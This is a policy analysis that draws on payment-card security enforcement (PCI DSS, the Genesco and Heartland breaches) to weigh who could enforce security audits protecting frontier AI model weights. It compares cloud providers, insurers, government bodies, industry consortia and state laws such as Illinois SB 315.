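Genesco, a Tennessee retailer of shoes and hats, sued Visa over one of these after-breach charges. The account below comes mainly from *Genesco, Inc. v. Visa U.S.A., Inc.* (2014), a memorandum by the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee about what evidence each side could demand. The court described the background but made no findings of fact.

In December 2009 an intruder used a supplier's account to log in to Genesco's network from an address in Belarus. The intruder reached the four machines that routed card payments and installed a program to copy the card data, which travelled unencrypted to Genesco's two acquirers, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, for approval.

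Issuers were the first to notice and report fraud on cards that had all been used at Genesco's shops, and Visa told Wells Fargo about it in June 2010. Genesco hired Trustwave to investigate that November, and the malware stayed on the machines until 1 December.

Trustwave reported in January 2011 that Genesco had failed three of the twelve principal requirements:

- Staff could reach the payment systems remotely from other parts of the company's network.
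- Suppliers' accounts were always switched on, and logging in took only one form of identification.
- The software that looks for altered files was not watching an important Windows folder.

These findings were expensive for Genesco because Visa's recovery programme applied only if somebody had broken the rules. Visa had to show only that a violation of PCI DSS "could have allowed" thieves to get the data, not that it caused the theft.

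Visa charged the two banks $13,298,900.16. Only $10,000 was a fine for failing to ensure that Genesco complied, and Visa presented the rest as repayment to issuers for counterfeit fraud and related costs. The banks passed the full amount on to Genesco. eWeek reported that about $12 million came from Genesco's account at Wells Fargo and $1.3 million from its account at Fifth Third.

In a review dated July 2011, a Visa employee agreed with Trustwave about the supplier accounts and the file monitoring, but did not agree that Genesco had broken the firewall requirement, since network segmentation is optional. In November Visa voted to apply its recovery programme, using only summaries that its staff had written.

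The banks could have appealed to Visa, but in October 2012 they and Genesco decided against it. They thought the process would favour Visa, which had also refused to hand over some of the information they wanted.

Genesco sued Visa in March 2013. It had paid the charges but was not a party to Visa's contracts with the banks, so it took over the banks' claims. According to Out-Law News (2013), Genesco argued that Visa had broken the law and its contracts. Genesco said it had complied with PCI DSS and that Visa had no factual basis for the charges.

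Genesco also argued that restarting its servers had overwritten the intruder's files. This could have reduced the bill, because Visa treated every card Genesco had processed over a year as compromised, according to Mondaq's *Visa Loses Motion to Dismiss in Genesco Case*.

Mondaq's *Genesco Testing Legality of Visa's Fine for Lack of PCI Compliance* reports that Genesco later asked for judgment, arguing that California law does not enforce contractual charges meant to punish rather than compensate. That argument is stronger for the $10,000 fine than for the other $13.3 million, if that money went to banks that had lost it. Merchants don't always want courts to call these charges penalties, since the merchant with the capped contract won because the court called them compensation.

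The court refused Visa's request to dismiss Genesco's claims for unfair competition and for the return of the money. ZwillGen's *Allegations That PCI Fines Violate Public Policy Survive Summary Judgement* explains that the court thought baseless charges could harm consumers, retailers and other banks. Although the title refers to summary judgement, this was an earlier ruling on a request to dismiss, so the court had to assume that Genesco's allegations were true.

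The dispute appears to have ended in a settlement in 2016. Genesco's accounts for its 2017 financial year include a gain of about $8.9 million, two-thirds of what Visa had charged, from settling litigation over the intrusion. No court seems to have decided whether the charges were lawful.

### Why the brands can police merchants

Card brands have reason to care about merchants' security because fraud costs their issuers money, and an unhappy issuer can move its customers to another brand. Cardholders who lose trust in a card may also use it less. Visa reserves its heaviest schedule of charges for violations that damage its goodwill, its systems or its other members.

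The card brands also have power over merchants, because a large retailer that refused Visa or Mastercard would lose a lot of sales. Bloomberg Law's *Visa Escapes Federal Damages Claims From Cardholders, Merchants* (2025) reports on lawsuits by merchants and cardholders that, like a US Justice Department case, accuse Visa of monopolising the debit card market. The judge rejected the claims for damages but let the plaintiffs seek a court order to change Visa's behaviour. If the lawsuits make it easier for merchants to do without Visa, Visa may find it harder to enforce a security standard.

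Finally, the card brands do not compete with retailers such as Genesco. Visa could not win customers from Genesco by charging it $13 million, and it has no shops of its own to treat leniently. A rival shoe chain in charge of enforcement would be tempted to punish Genesco harshly and go easy on itself.

An enforcer in another industry would have to meet the same three conditions:

1. It suffers when a company it polices has poor security.
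2. It can withhold something that the company cannot do without.
3. It does not compete with the companies it polices.

Even the card brands meet these conditions imperfectly. A brand earns fees from careless retailers as well as careful ones, so it has some reason to be lenient with its biggest merchants. Visa and Mastercard also compete, and each might fear that strict rules would put off merchants and acquirers, though the common standard reduces this worry.

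For AI developers, the condition about competition would count against some otherwise obvious enforcers, such as a cloud company that trains rival models.

### How far the enforcement depends on government

Mitch and colleagues outline three compliance regimes and expect an industry-led certification scheme for AI to have the weakest incentives, because a company that stayed out would risk only its reputation. They expect the best compliance where an enforcer has legal authority. The card regime is therefore useful evidence for private enforcement only if its power does not come from government.

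The card brands enforce compliance mostly through contracts. Visa charged Genesco's banks under its contracts with them, and the banks recovered the money under their own contracts with Genesco. No government agency had to approve the charges. Genesco was the one that went to court, and only after it had paid.

Three US states have written parts of the standard into law or made breached businesses pay issuers' costs, but they did so after the brands had set up their own enforcement.

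| State | Main duty or liability | Connection with PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (2007) | Businesses may not keep verification codes, PINs or full stripe data after a payment is approved, or for more than 48 hours afterwards for debit payments with a PIN. A business that breaks the ban and suffers a breach must repay issuers' reasonable costs. | Copies one of its rules |
| Nevada (2009) | Businesses that accept cards must comply with the current version of the standard. | Protects those that comply from damages, except for gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
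| Washington (2010) | Large businesses and processors that fail to take reasonable care must repay issuers for replacing cards after a breach. | Protects those that passed an assessment in the previous year |

Only Nevada legally requires compliance with the whole standard. The laws in Minnesota and Washington mainly give issuers another way to recover costs that the brands' programmes already cover in part. Under Washington's law, an assessment from the past year protects a merchant even if the assessment later proves wrong, whereas Visa has investigators check again after a breach. Visa can charge a bank for a merchant's failings without relying on any of these state laws.

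The brands do rely on government in a broader sense. Banks and merchants honour these contracts partly because courts enforce them, and First Data lost its money when a court would not enforce them. Governments also license and supervise the banks in the chain. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card payments to $50. This leaves most of the loss with banks and merchants, giving them a reason to support a security standard.

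The claim that card enforcement depends on government-authorised powers is therefore true of its legal background, but the brands' powers to charge and exclude come from owning networks that merchants want to use. The electricity industry's standards body had nothing comparable to withhold, so it needed help from Congress. An AI industry body would probably need similar legal backing unless it controlled something developers could not do without.

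### What merchants object to

Merchants complain that they have to pay to make up for weaknesses in a payment system that banks and card brands designed. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so anyone who copies it can make a working fake card. In 2007 the National Retail Federation, a US trade group, also objected that card companies expected shops to keep card numbers in case of disputes, while the security rules made shops responsible for protecting those numbers.

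Genesco's breach gives this complaint some support. The intruder copied card data while it was unencrypted. PCI DSS required encryption only when the data crossed public networks, so a merchant could follow that rule and still send unencrypted card numbers over its own network.

Visa calls protecting the payment system "a shared responsibility", and the brands have improved its design. Chip cards create a new code for each payment, which makes copied data much less useful for counterfeiting. The cost of counterfeit fraud generally falls on whichever side has not adopted chips. Visa and Mastercard also waive the yearly proof of compliance for many merchants that adopt safer technology.

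This reply is stronger now than it was when thieves hacked Genesco. Visa introduced the liability rule for US shops only in 2015, about ten years after Britain had a similar one, and shops had to buy new terminals.

A frontier developer would have less reason to make the same complaint, because it trains the model itself and decides where to keep the weights. It could still fairly object to being penalized for weaknesses in chips it has to buy from someone else.

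Merchants also object that each brand acts as both rule-maker and judge. Visa writes its rules, decides whether a bank has broken them, sets the charge and makes the final decision on any appeal. The bank has 30 days to appeal and must produce new evidence and pay a $5,000 fee, which it gets back if it wins.

Only the bank can appeal a charge, although the merchant usually ends up paying it. A bank that expects the merchant to cover the charge has little reason to spend money fighting it. Genesco could challenge Visa only because it was willing to take over the banks' claims and go through a long lawsuit.

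Visa defends its investigation fees by saying that they encourage companies to cooperate, which helps contain breaches quickly and reduce fraud. When it departs from its usual charges, it considers the damage, the bank's record and the effect on the payment system. Visa could also argue that it does not keep the money from after-breach charges, which mostly repay issuers. However, issuers are Visa's customers, and a generous recovery programme helps keep them happy.

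Visa controls appeals everywhere except Chile, where its members can take disputes about non-compliance to an impartial third party. Outside review is evidently compatible with running a card network. An enforcement scheme for model weights should offer outside review from the start, and the developer should be able to appeal directly even if the penalty formally falls on another company.

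## Who could enforce security audits of AI developers

The card brands lose money when merchants are careless, control something that merchants need, and do not run shops themselves. Nobody meets all three conditions for AI developers. The table shows how the main candidates compare on each one. These assessments are inferences, since hardly anyone has tried such arrangements with AI developers.

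| Candidate | Would a theft of weights harm it? | Do developers need it? | Does it compete with them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Somewhat, especially as investors | Yes | The largest ones do |
| Chip suppliers | Slightly, or more as investors | Yes, until they deliver the chips | Some do |
| Large customers | Slightly | Only if many act together | Mostly not |
| Insurers | Up to the limit of the policy | Not unless a law or lender requires cover | No |
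| Government buyers | Yes | Partly | No |
| An industry consortium | Somewhat, through its members | No | Its members do |
| The state, through law | Yes | Yes | No |

### Suppliers of computing power

Frontier developers need accelerators to train and run models, and most rent at least some from a cloud company. The cloud company could write a security standard into the rental contract, much as acquirers do with merchants, and suspend a developer that failed its audit. It could also check some of the controls itself, because it runs the buildings and the host machines.

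But the big cloud companies have conflicts of interest with the developers they would be policing. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three train their own models. An investor has good reason to want the weights kept safe, but suspending the developer would reduce its rental income and the value of its stake. A cloud company with no stake in a developer might be tempted to use a failed audit to slow down a rival. It would also learn a lot about that rival's defences.

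The size of the contracts is another problem. Suppose a cloud company earns $10 billion a year from one developer. Suspending that developer for a month would cost the company about $830 million, and the developer might then move to another provider. Visa has so many merchants that losing a typical one would barely affect its revenue.

Chip suppliers have the most power before they deliver the chips. Nvidia, the largest, could refuse to fill a new order, but it cannot take back accelerators already running in someone else's data centre. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Google designs its own chips and competes with the developers that use them. A chip supplier could probably do more for weight security by building the missing memory protections into its products than by punishing its customers.

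### Customers and insurers

A bank that uses an AI model would suffer if the developer leaked the bank's data, but a theft of the model's weights would hardly affect it. Any security audit the bank asks for will therefore probably cover its data rather than the weights. A single bank also has little influence over a developer with thousands of customers. Many large customers could influence the developer by asking for the same attestation, which would take them little effort, but they would first need a common standard to ask for.

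Insurers do not train models, and they want honest audits because they pay when things go wrong, but only up to the policy limit. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that the US government provides the next tier. If stolen weights did $10 billion of damage, an insurer with a $500 million policy would bear 5% of it.

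According to Thomas, insurers have recently reduced their clients' ordinary cybersecurity risk after decades of failure, largely by getting them to adopt basic measures such as multifactor login and prompt patching. They could probably get AI developers to adopt the basic items on a weight-security checklist too. They would find it much harder to judge defences against attacks by a state, because they have almost no past claims from which to estimate the risk.

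### Governments as buyers and lawmakers

A government could refuse to buy from developers that fail an audit. It has a strong interest in doing so, since a stolen model could strengthen a rival state. But Mitch and colleagues note that such programmes work only if companies value the contracts enough to bear the cost. A company that finds the US rules on handling classified information too burdensome can give up classified work, and a developer that earns most of its money from private customers could likewise give up government contracts.

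The buyer may also want the product too much to wait for the audit. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, fell behind as more providers applied, and some agencies used unapproved services in the meantime.

As a lawmaker, the state can withhold permission to operate, which matters more than its business as a customer. The US government has already come close to doing this. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

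These episodes show that the state meets the most important condition, but they are a poor model for an audit. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the August 2026 plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the administration was holding back releases on "unspecified criteria". Developers can't prepare for an audit without published criteria like those PCI DSS gives merchants.

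State enforcement also needs staff and continuing political support, whereas the card brands' rules do not depend on a vote or a yearly budget. Mitch and colleagues found that the number of investigators enforcing the US health-privacy law fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. Congress let the legal authority for chemical-plant security rules expire in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce them.

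### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues worked out four ways to organise AI security. They studied other industries and held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. Few interviewees worked for AI developers at the time, so the options reflect developers' views less than one might like.

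| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law (SAFE-AI) | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification (FASSO) | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | High |

Under SAFE-AI, Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and sort developers into tiers by how much computing power they used for training. A developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to write a security plan, undergo regular audits, let government testers try to break in, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. If it failed an audit, it might have 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days to fix a moderate one. After that, the regulator could fine the developer or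 halt its training runs.

SecureAI would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. A developer that wanted federal customers would hire an accredited assessor, submit a security plan and receive an authorisation that lasted perhaps two years. The government could suspend or revoke the authorisation if the developer did not fix a fault. The White House budget office could start the programme through its procurement guidance, without a new law from Congress.

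The study gives SAFE-AI the top mark for security partly because it would defend against states, but suggests that its rules aim for roughly SL3 and SL4. Only SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states in their top-priority operations. SecureAI has the strictest target in the study, aiming for SL5 in its highest tier, for models that handle secret government data, but developers could decline to join the programme.

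Under voluntary cooperation, each developer would choose its own security. The government would help by working on standards, sharing intelligence, and giving developers access to its penetration testers and staff-vetting programmes. A developer that already wanted to improve might benefit a great deal, but one that didn't could ignore this help.

### FASSO and the card regime

The option closest to the card regime is a hypothetical body called the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). A developer would register its model, assess itself and then hire an outside auditor. A FASSO committee would review the results and list certified models in a public registry. Another committee would accredit the auditors, and a neutral panel would settle disputes. If a developer failed to fix a fault, FASSO could suspend its certificate and publish a summary of what it had done wrong.

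FASSO would resemble PCI DSS mostly in its paperwork. Merchants advise the PCI Council but do not run the card brands' compliance programmes. FASSO's core committees would include the leading developers, along with security experts and government liaisons who could not vote, so developers would in effect help decide whether they had complied. FASSO could also withhold only its certificate.

Mitch and colleagues rate FASSO medium-low on security because its organisers might write a lenient standard to attract members. The electricity industry offers some evidence for this worry. A review of its industry-written cybersecurity rules found that they did not fully cover a leading standards organisation's best practice.

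They rate voluntary membership medium-low on compliance because a developer would risk only its reputation by staying out, and competition gives it reasons to do so. For example, it might fear losing ground to foreign developers that spend less on security. Publishing failures would give members a reason to comply, but it would also make joining riskier, because only members could publicly lose a certificate.

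The study also gives a counterargument. Expensive or complicated controls do not always protect better than simple ones, and the people who run training clusters may know which measures give the most protection for their cost. For example, an engineer might know that reducing the number of people who can export checkpoints from 60 to 6 would take a week and protect the weights better than an expensive monitoring system. Developers that helped write the rules might also take them more seriously, and could update them faster than a government could. The US government, for example, had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade when reviewers examined it.

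This is a good argument for letting developers help draft a standard, but a weaker one for letting them decide who has met it. The US Defense Department used to let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found that some of them lacked multifactor login. Expertise also raises FASSO's security rating more than its compliance rating, because even excellent controls have no effect at a developer that never joins.

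A government could make certification more attractive by attaching a legal benefit to it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opted in and met a body's standard would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The body could then enforce its standard by revoking certification, and with it that protection.

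However, the reward does not fit weight security very well. Protection from claims about customers' misuse might not cover harm done with a stolen model, because a thief is not a customer. Lawmakers could extend the protection to theft, but the developer would then have less to lose if a thief got past the certified defences.

### What the law requires

Three US states and the European Union have laws that bear on weight security. Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit.

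| Law | What it asks about weights | Who checks | Against what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A published description of how the developer secures unreleased weights | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | The law's own requirements and the developer's framework |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | A state office, with no required outside audit | The developer's framework |
| California SB 53 | The same | The attorney general, with no required outside audit | The developer's framework |
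| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure | The European Commission, when it chooses to | The general duty, with details in a voluntary code |

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders.

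The law does not set a standard for that protection. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. Suppose one developer promises that two people will approve every export of its weights, and an auditor finds three exports that only one person approved. Another developer promises only "appropriate access controls" and has them. The auditor would record a deviation only for the first developer, even though it may be much more secure. PCI DSS would hold both companies to the same rule.

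The law also does not define "unreleased". The word could mean weights that the developer has not published for download, which would include those of a model that customers use only through an interface. It could also mean models that are not yet on sale, which would exclude the copies on the servers that customers use. The first reading makes much more sense as a security rule.

The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The law does not mention expertise in preventing theft, and it requires no licence like the QSA's. As in the card regime, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

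Illinois lets auditors see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require them to read the material on site without taking notes or making copies. This arrangement is close to the secure reading room that Volkov and his co-authors proposed.

The state may see less than the auditor does. The developer publishes a redacted report and sends the same version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact what is necessary to protect its cybersecurity. It would probably redact a detailed account of weak defences around the weights, so the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties, might never read it. Another clause mentions unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, so lawmakers evidently expected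 the state to obtain some. By contrast, a card acquirer has to review the assessor's report before it tells Mastercard whether a merchant complies.

The law's duty to report incidents is also narrow. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that found a stolen copy of its weights on a foreign server might not have to report it as one. By contrast, Visa expects to be told of a suspected breach within three days, whether or not anyone has used the cards.

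The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required an annual audit of safety and security protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the audit. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* finds that the state copied California's language on frameworks, including the item on unreleased weights.

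The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives rulemaking authority to the Department of Financial Services, so New York may yet go further than California. The department already enforces cybersecurity rules for financial institutions and would know how to write specific security requirements, if the courts agreed that the law allowed it to.

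California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, as Illinois law does. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer to explain any redaction as far as it safely can and to keep the full text for five years. Outsiders can therefore see that something was removed, but no auditor has to check the redacted text.

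The EU comes closest to a common standard. Its AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a 2025 European Commission code of practice describes what this might involve. A company that signs the code must decide which attackers it intends to stop, including outside criminals and insiders. The code also lists measures for unreleased weights, such as keeping a record of everywhere they are stored and encrypting them in storage and transit. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must find another way to show that it meets the Act.

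The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself or through independent experts, but it does not send an assessor every year. So a developer could go a long time without an outsider checking its register of copies.

### What a violation costs

An Illinois developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's maximums are the same, according to a bill summary on BillTrack50. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SAFE-AI, RAND's statutory option, would cap a developer's total fines at a fixed share of revenue, such as 2%.

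| Maximum penalty | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois or New York, first violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.002%) |
| Illinois or New York, each later violation | $3 million (0.6%) | $3 million (0.006%) |
| SAFE-AI, with a 2% cap | $10 million | $1 billion |
| EU AI Act | €15 million (about 3%) | $1.5 billion |

The US state laws apply their audit or framework duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a first penalty can never exceed 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit with moderate assurance to cost $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit in Illinois could pay slightly less in penalties than it would have paid for the audit. It would do worse the following year, when the maximum penalty triples.

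The attorney general also has to win the penalty in court, whereas Visa can collect through its contracts. Under Visa's general schedule, a fault that a merchant ignores for a year costs about $2.3 million, more than Illinois could demand from a much richer company for a first violation. Bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more than the penalty.

SAFE-AI would penalize delay with a daily charge. In the study's example, the penalty for a critical violation starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would reach its $1 billion cap after 198 days. A developer with $500 million in revenue would reach its cap on the first day, so the daily charge would give it no further reason to fix the violation sooner, and the regulator would have to resort to halting its operations.

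### Proposals for a body like FINRA

Several proposals in 2026 would combine the expertise of an industry body with the power of the state. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Brokers must join FINRA and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. FINRA can bar brokers from the business, which gives it leverage over its members that FASSO would lack.

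Thomas suggested such a body for AI in April. Google published its own version in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the idea in July. Thomas also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would answer to the SEC.

The body could build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk. As of April, every major US developer except xAI belonged to it, according to Thomas. The forum lacked compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight. Congress would have to provide all three, along with an antitrust exemption so that competitors could agree on safety rules.

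The design is meant to address the conflict of interest among rivals. In April, Thomas wanted each member company to have a seat on the board. By July, Thomas preferred a majority of independent members, with the industry seats filled by election so that no single company could easily push through rules that suited it. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. This would be much fairer than appealing to Visa against a charge that Visa itself imposed.

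Thomas also argues that rivalry could help with enforcement, because each rule burdens some developers more than others and at least one company will usually want the body to enforce it. This might work for weight security, since a developer that had paid for isolated storage would not want a competitor to skip it. But a handful of companies that expect to face one another's complaints every year could also learn not to complain. The supervising agency would therefore need the power to act when the body did not, which the proposal gives it.

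A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. If they took in $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $100 million, enough to pay 100 engineers $1 million each, the salary Thomas uses as a benchmark. The levy would also spread the cost widely enough that no single developer could threaten the body's budget.

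The proposals mainly cover testing models before deployment, which would come too late to protect weights, because a thief can steal a checkpoint halfway through training. A weight-security rule would have to apply from the first valuable checkpoint. Thomas proposes that examiners audit a developer's practices from data selection onwards, so the same visits could include checks on how the developer stores checkpoints.

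### The case for keeping power in government

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a body like FINRA would not stay private for long. When Congress set up the system in 1934, it let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves. The SEC's chairman said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, after the exchanges had fallen short. An AI body might follow the same path and become as slow as the agency it was meant to replace.

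Under the US Constitution, Congress cannot give coercive power to a private body without government supervision. In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Suppose an auditor found an open route to a developer's weights, and the private body enforcing the audits ordered the developer to stop training that evening. If a court treated the order like an expulsion, the body might have to wait for a government agency to agree.

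Under ARI's plan, senior federal officials could halt a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This would suit a case of exposed model weights quite well, because the developer might fix the exposure before the hearing.

The Cato Institute would split the work among several private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject, and leave penalties to the government. A cybersecurity body might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Weight security would fit better under that body than under a financial regulator such as the SEC. Dividing weight security further, with one body covering biological risk and another covering hacking, would make no sense because both would be checking the same file in the same store.

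ARI gives government a larger role from the start. Federal examiners would inspect every covered developer, since no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. If such a market emerged, each developer would eventually choose one accredited verifier for each type of risk, and the government would assign another. The government would still do some of the examinations itself, which would let it compare the verifiers' findings with its own.

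For weight audits, the most useful part of ARI's plan is its distinction between checking whether a developer follows its own framework, as the Illinois audit does, and checking whether the framework is good enough. ARI would never let a private body make the second judgment. The second check would catch the developer that promised only "appropriate access controls". However, ARI's five initial risk areas don't include weight theft, so the regulator would have to add it or treat it as part of managing the others.

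### Developers outside the club

A group of AI developers would have less power to enforce rules than Visa, whose rules apply to any shop in the world that wants to take its cards. The group could enforce security audits only on its members, and a developer abroad can sell to much of the world without joining.

A developer can also avoid a security audit by publishing its weights. The state laws cover the security of unreleased weights, so that duty ends once anyone can download the model. A merchant can similarly shrink its PCI DSS assessment by getting rid of its card numbers, but that leaves nothing to steal, whereas publishing weights makes them available to everyone. A security audit cannot prevent this because publication is not theft, so a government that wanted to prevent it would need a separate rule about which models developers may publish.

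Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also affect how much protection other models need. The EU's code of practice exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable open-weight model is already available. This is sensible, since a thief has little reason to steal the weaker one. But a developer could lose much of its reason to guard a model once a competitor releases a better one with open weights.

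US state law only partly reaches foreign developers. New York's law covers developers that make frontier models available in the state. It does not treat companies that only host or build on others' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An American cloud company could therefore offer a foreign open-weight model without taking on the law's duties, and the state might struggle to collect a penalty from the company that trained it.

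Thomas would enforce the rules through the companies that bring foreign models into the country. Cloud hosts and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model until the industry body had certified the US version. The supervising agency would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and anyone deploying one would have to attest that they had not weakened its safeguards. Thomas expects this to work better for businesses than for individuals, who can find ways around a block.

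This might keep unsafe models out of American offices, but it would do little for weight security. Certifying the copy in a US data centre doesn't show whether the copies abroad are secure, and a thief could steal the weights from any of them. A government could demand an audit of every copy before letting the model in, but a Chinese developer would be unlikely to open its data centres to American assessors. Thomas similarly expects Congress to refuse Chinese companies a vote on rules for models used in the US.

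Google proposes that each country eventually test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. This could work fairly easily for tests of a model's behaviour, because each country could repeat some of another's tests. But to check another country's audit of a weight store, a country would have to visit the store. A government that wanted the weights for its own purposes would also be a poor judge of whether they were safe from it.

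## What breaches reveal about the regime, and what weight theft would not

An enforcer can act only on a failure that somebody has noticed. The card industry tends to notice large thefts eventually, because thieves must use or sell the stolen numbers to profit, and every purchase leaves a record at a bank.

### How a card theft comes to light

Suppose a bank finds fraudulent charges on 500 of its cards in one week. The cards' histories show that 420 of the owners had recently bought fuel from the same chain of petrol stations, although only 4% of the bank's customers normally shop there. By chance, the bank would expect about 20 of the 500 to have done so. It can be almost certain that someone stole the card numbers from the chain, or from a company that handles its payments, even if the chain has noticed nothing. Fraud analysts call such a place a common point of purchase.

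The card brand collects these reports from issuers and alerts the acquirer. The breached company then hires an approved forensic investigator, who looks for malware, traces the route the thieves took, and checks which PCI DSS requirements the company had broken. The brand can use the findings to charge the acquirer for losses, as Visa did with Genesco's banks.

Breaches also lead to new rules. In 2018 attackers planted malicious code on an airline's website and captured card details from 380,000 transactions as customers typed them in, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*. To counter this kind of attack, version 4 of PCI DSS requires companies to list and authorise every script that runs on a payment page. The rule became compulsory in March 2025, more than six years after the airline's breach.

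### Heartland Payment Systems, 2008

Heartland processed card payments for more than 250,000 businesses. It believed its office network was separate from its payment network, so Trustwave's scans for known weaknesses in August and September 2007 left out a payroll program on the office network. That program had a flaw that let outsiders send it commands through a web form.

A hacker used the flaw to plant malware in late December. Heartland noticed it within two days and tried to remove it, but missed some. At least three connections joined the two networks, including one that the chief technology officer had set up. The first known intrusion into the payment network was on 14 May 2008, and the thieves then copied card data as it passed through.

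Trustwave carried out its yearly assessment between those two dates. It interviewed 18 employees, reviewed 17 documents and reported in April that Heartland complied. According to an internal Trustwave email, Heartland had described the December incident as a weakness it had found, without saying that anyone had exploited it. A Trustwave employee later said that Trustwave would have looked much more carefully if there had been evidence of an actual breach.

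Visa contacted Heartland about suspected fraud on 27 October 2008, ten months after the hacker first got in. The thieves took more than 88 million card numbers in all. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) reports on a workshop where the company's chief executive, Robert Carr, said the forensic firm needed six weeks to find the cause. Carr also said that assessors had certified Heartland several times while the flaw was present, even though thieves had used the same method on many other companies.

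The official verdict changed when Visa found eight violations of PCI DSS and told Heartland to stop using Trustwave for this work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach*. iTnews' *Trustwave sued for $40m over Heartland PCI-DSS checks* reports that one violation was a lack of network access monitoring. Heartland paid $60 million to settle with Visa, and the breach cost it more than $148 million in all.

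Two insurers paid Heartland $30 million and tried to recover it from Trustwave, Heartland's assessor. Their position was stronger than Merrick Bank's had been against Savvis, because they could rely on Heartland's contracts with Trustwave. But the contract that covered the 2008 assessment limited Trustwave's liability to gross negligence and capped it at the fees Heartland had paid. Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reports that Trustwave also argued its assessment was no guarantee against a breach. Even the insurers' own expert said that "security is not a thing you can validate". In March 2024, almost sixteen years after the thieves reached the payment network, a Delaware judge ruled that the two sides still disagreed about too many facts to decide the case without a trial.

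It is hard to say how much of this was Trustwave's fault. The card industry's scanning rules made Heartland responsible for deciding what to scan, and Heartland had not fully disclosed the December attack. But an assessor who had tried to get from the office network to the payment network might have found one of the three connections.

### Target, 2013

An assessor certified Target's payment-card security in September 2013. Thieves later got into the retailer's network with a refrigeration contractor's credentials and used malware to copy card data from the checkout terminals between 27 November and 15 December. Target's security software raised alarms about the malware, but staff did not act on them in time. The US Justice Department told the company about the theft on 12 December.

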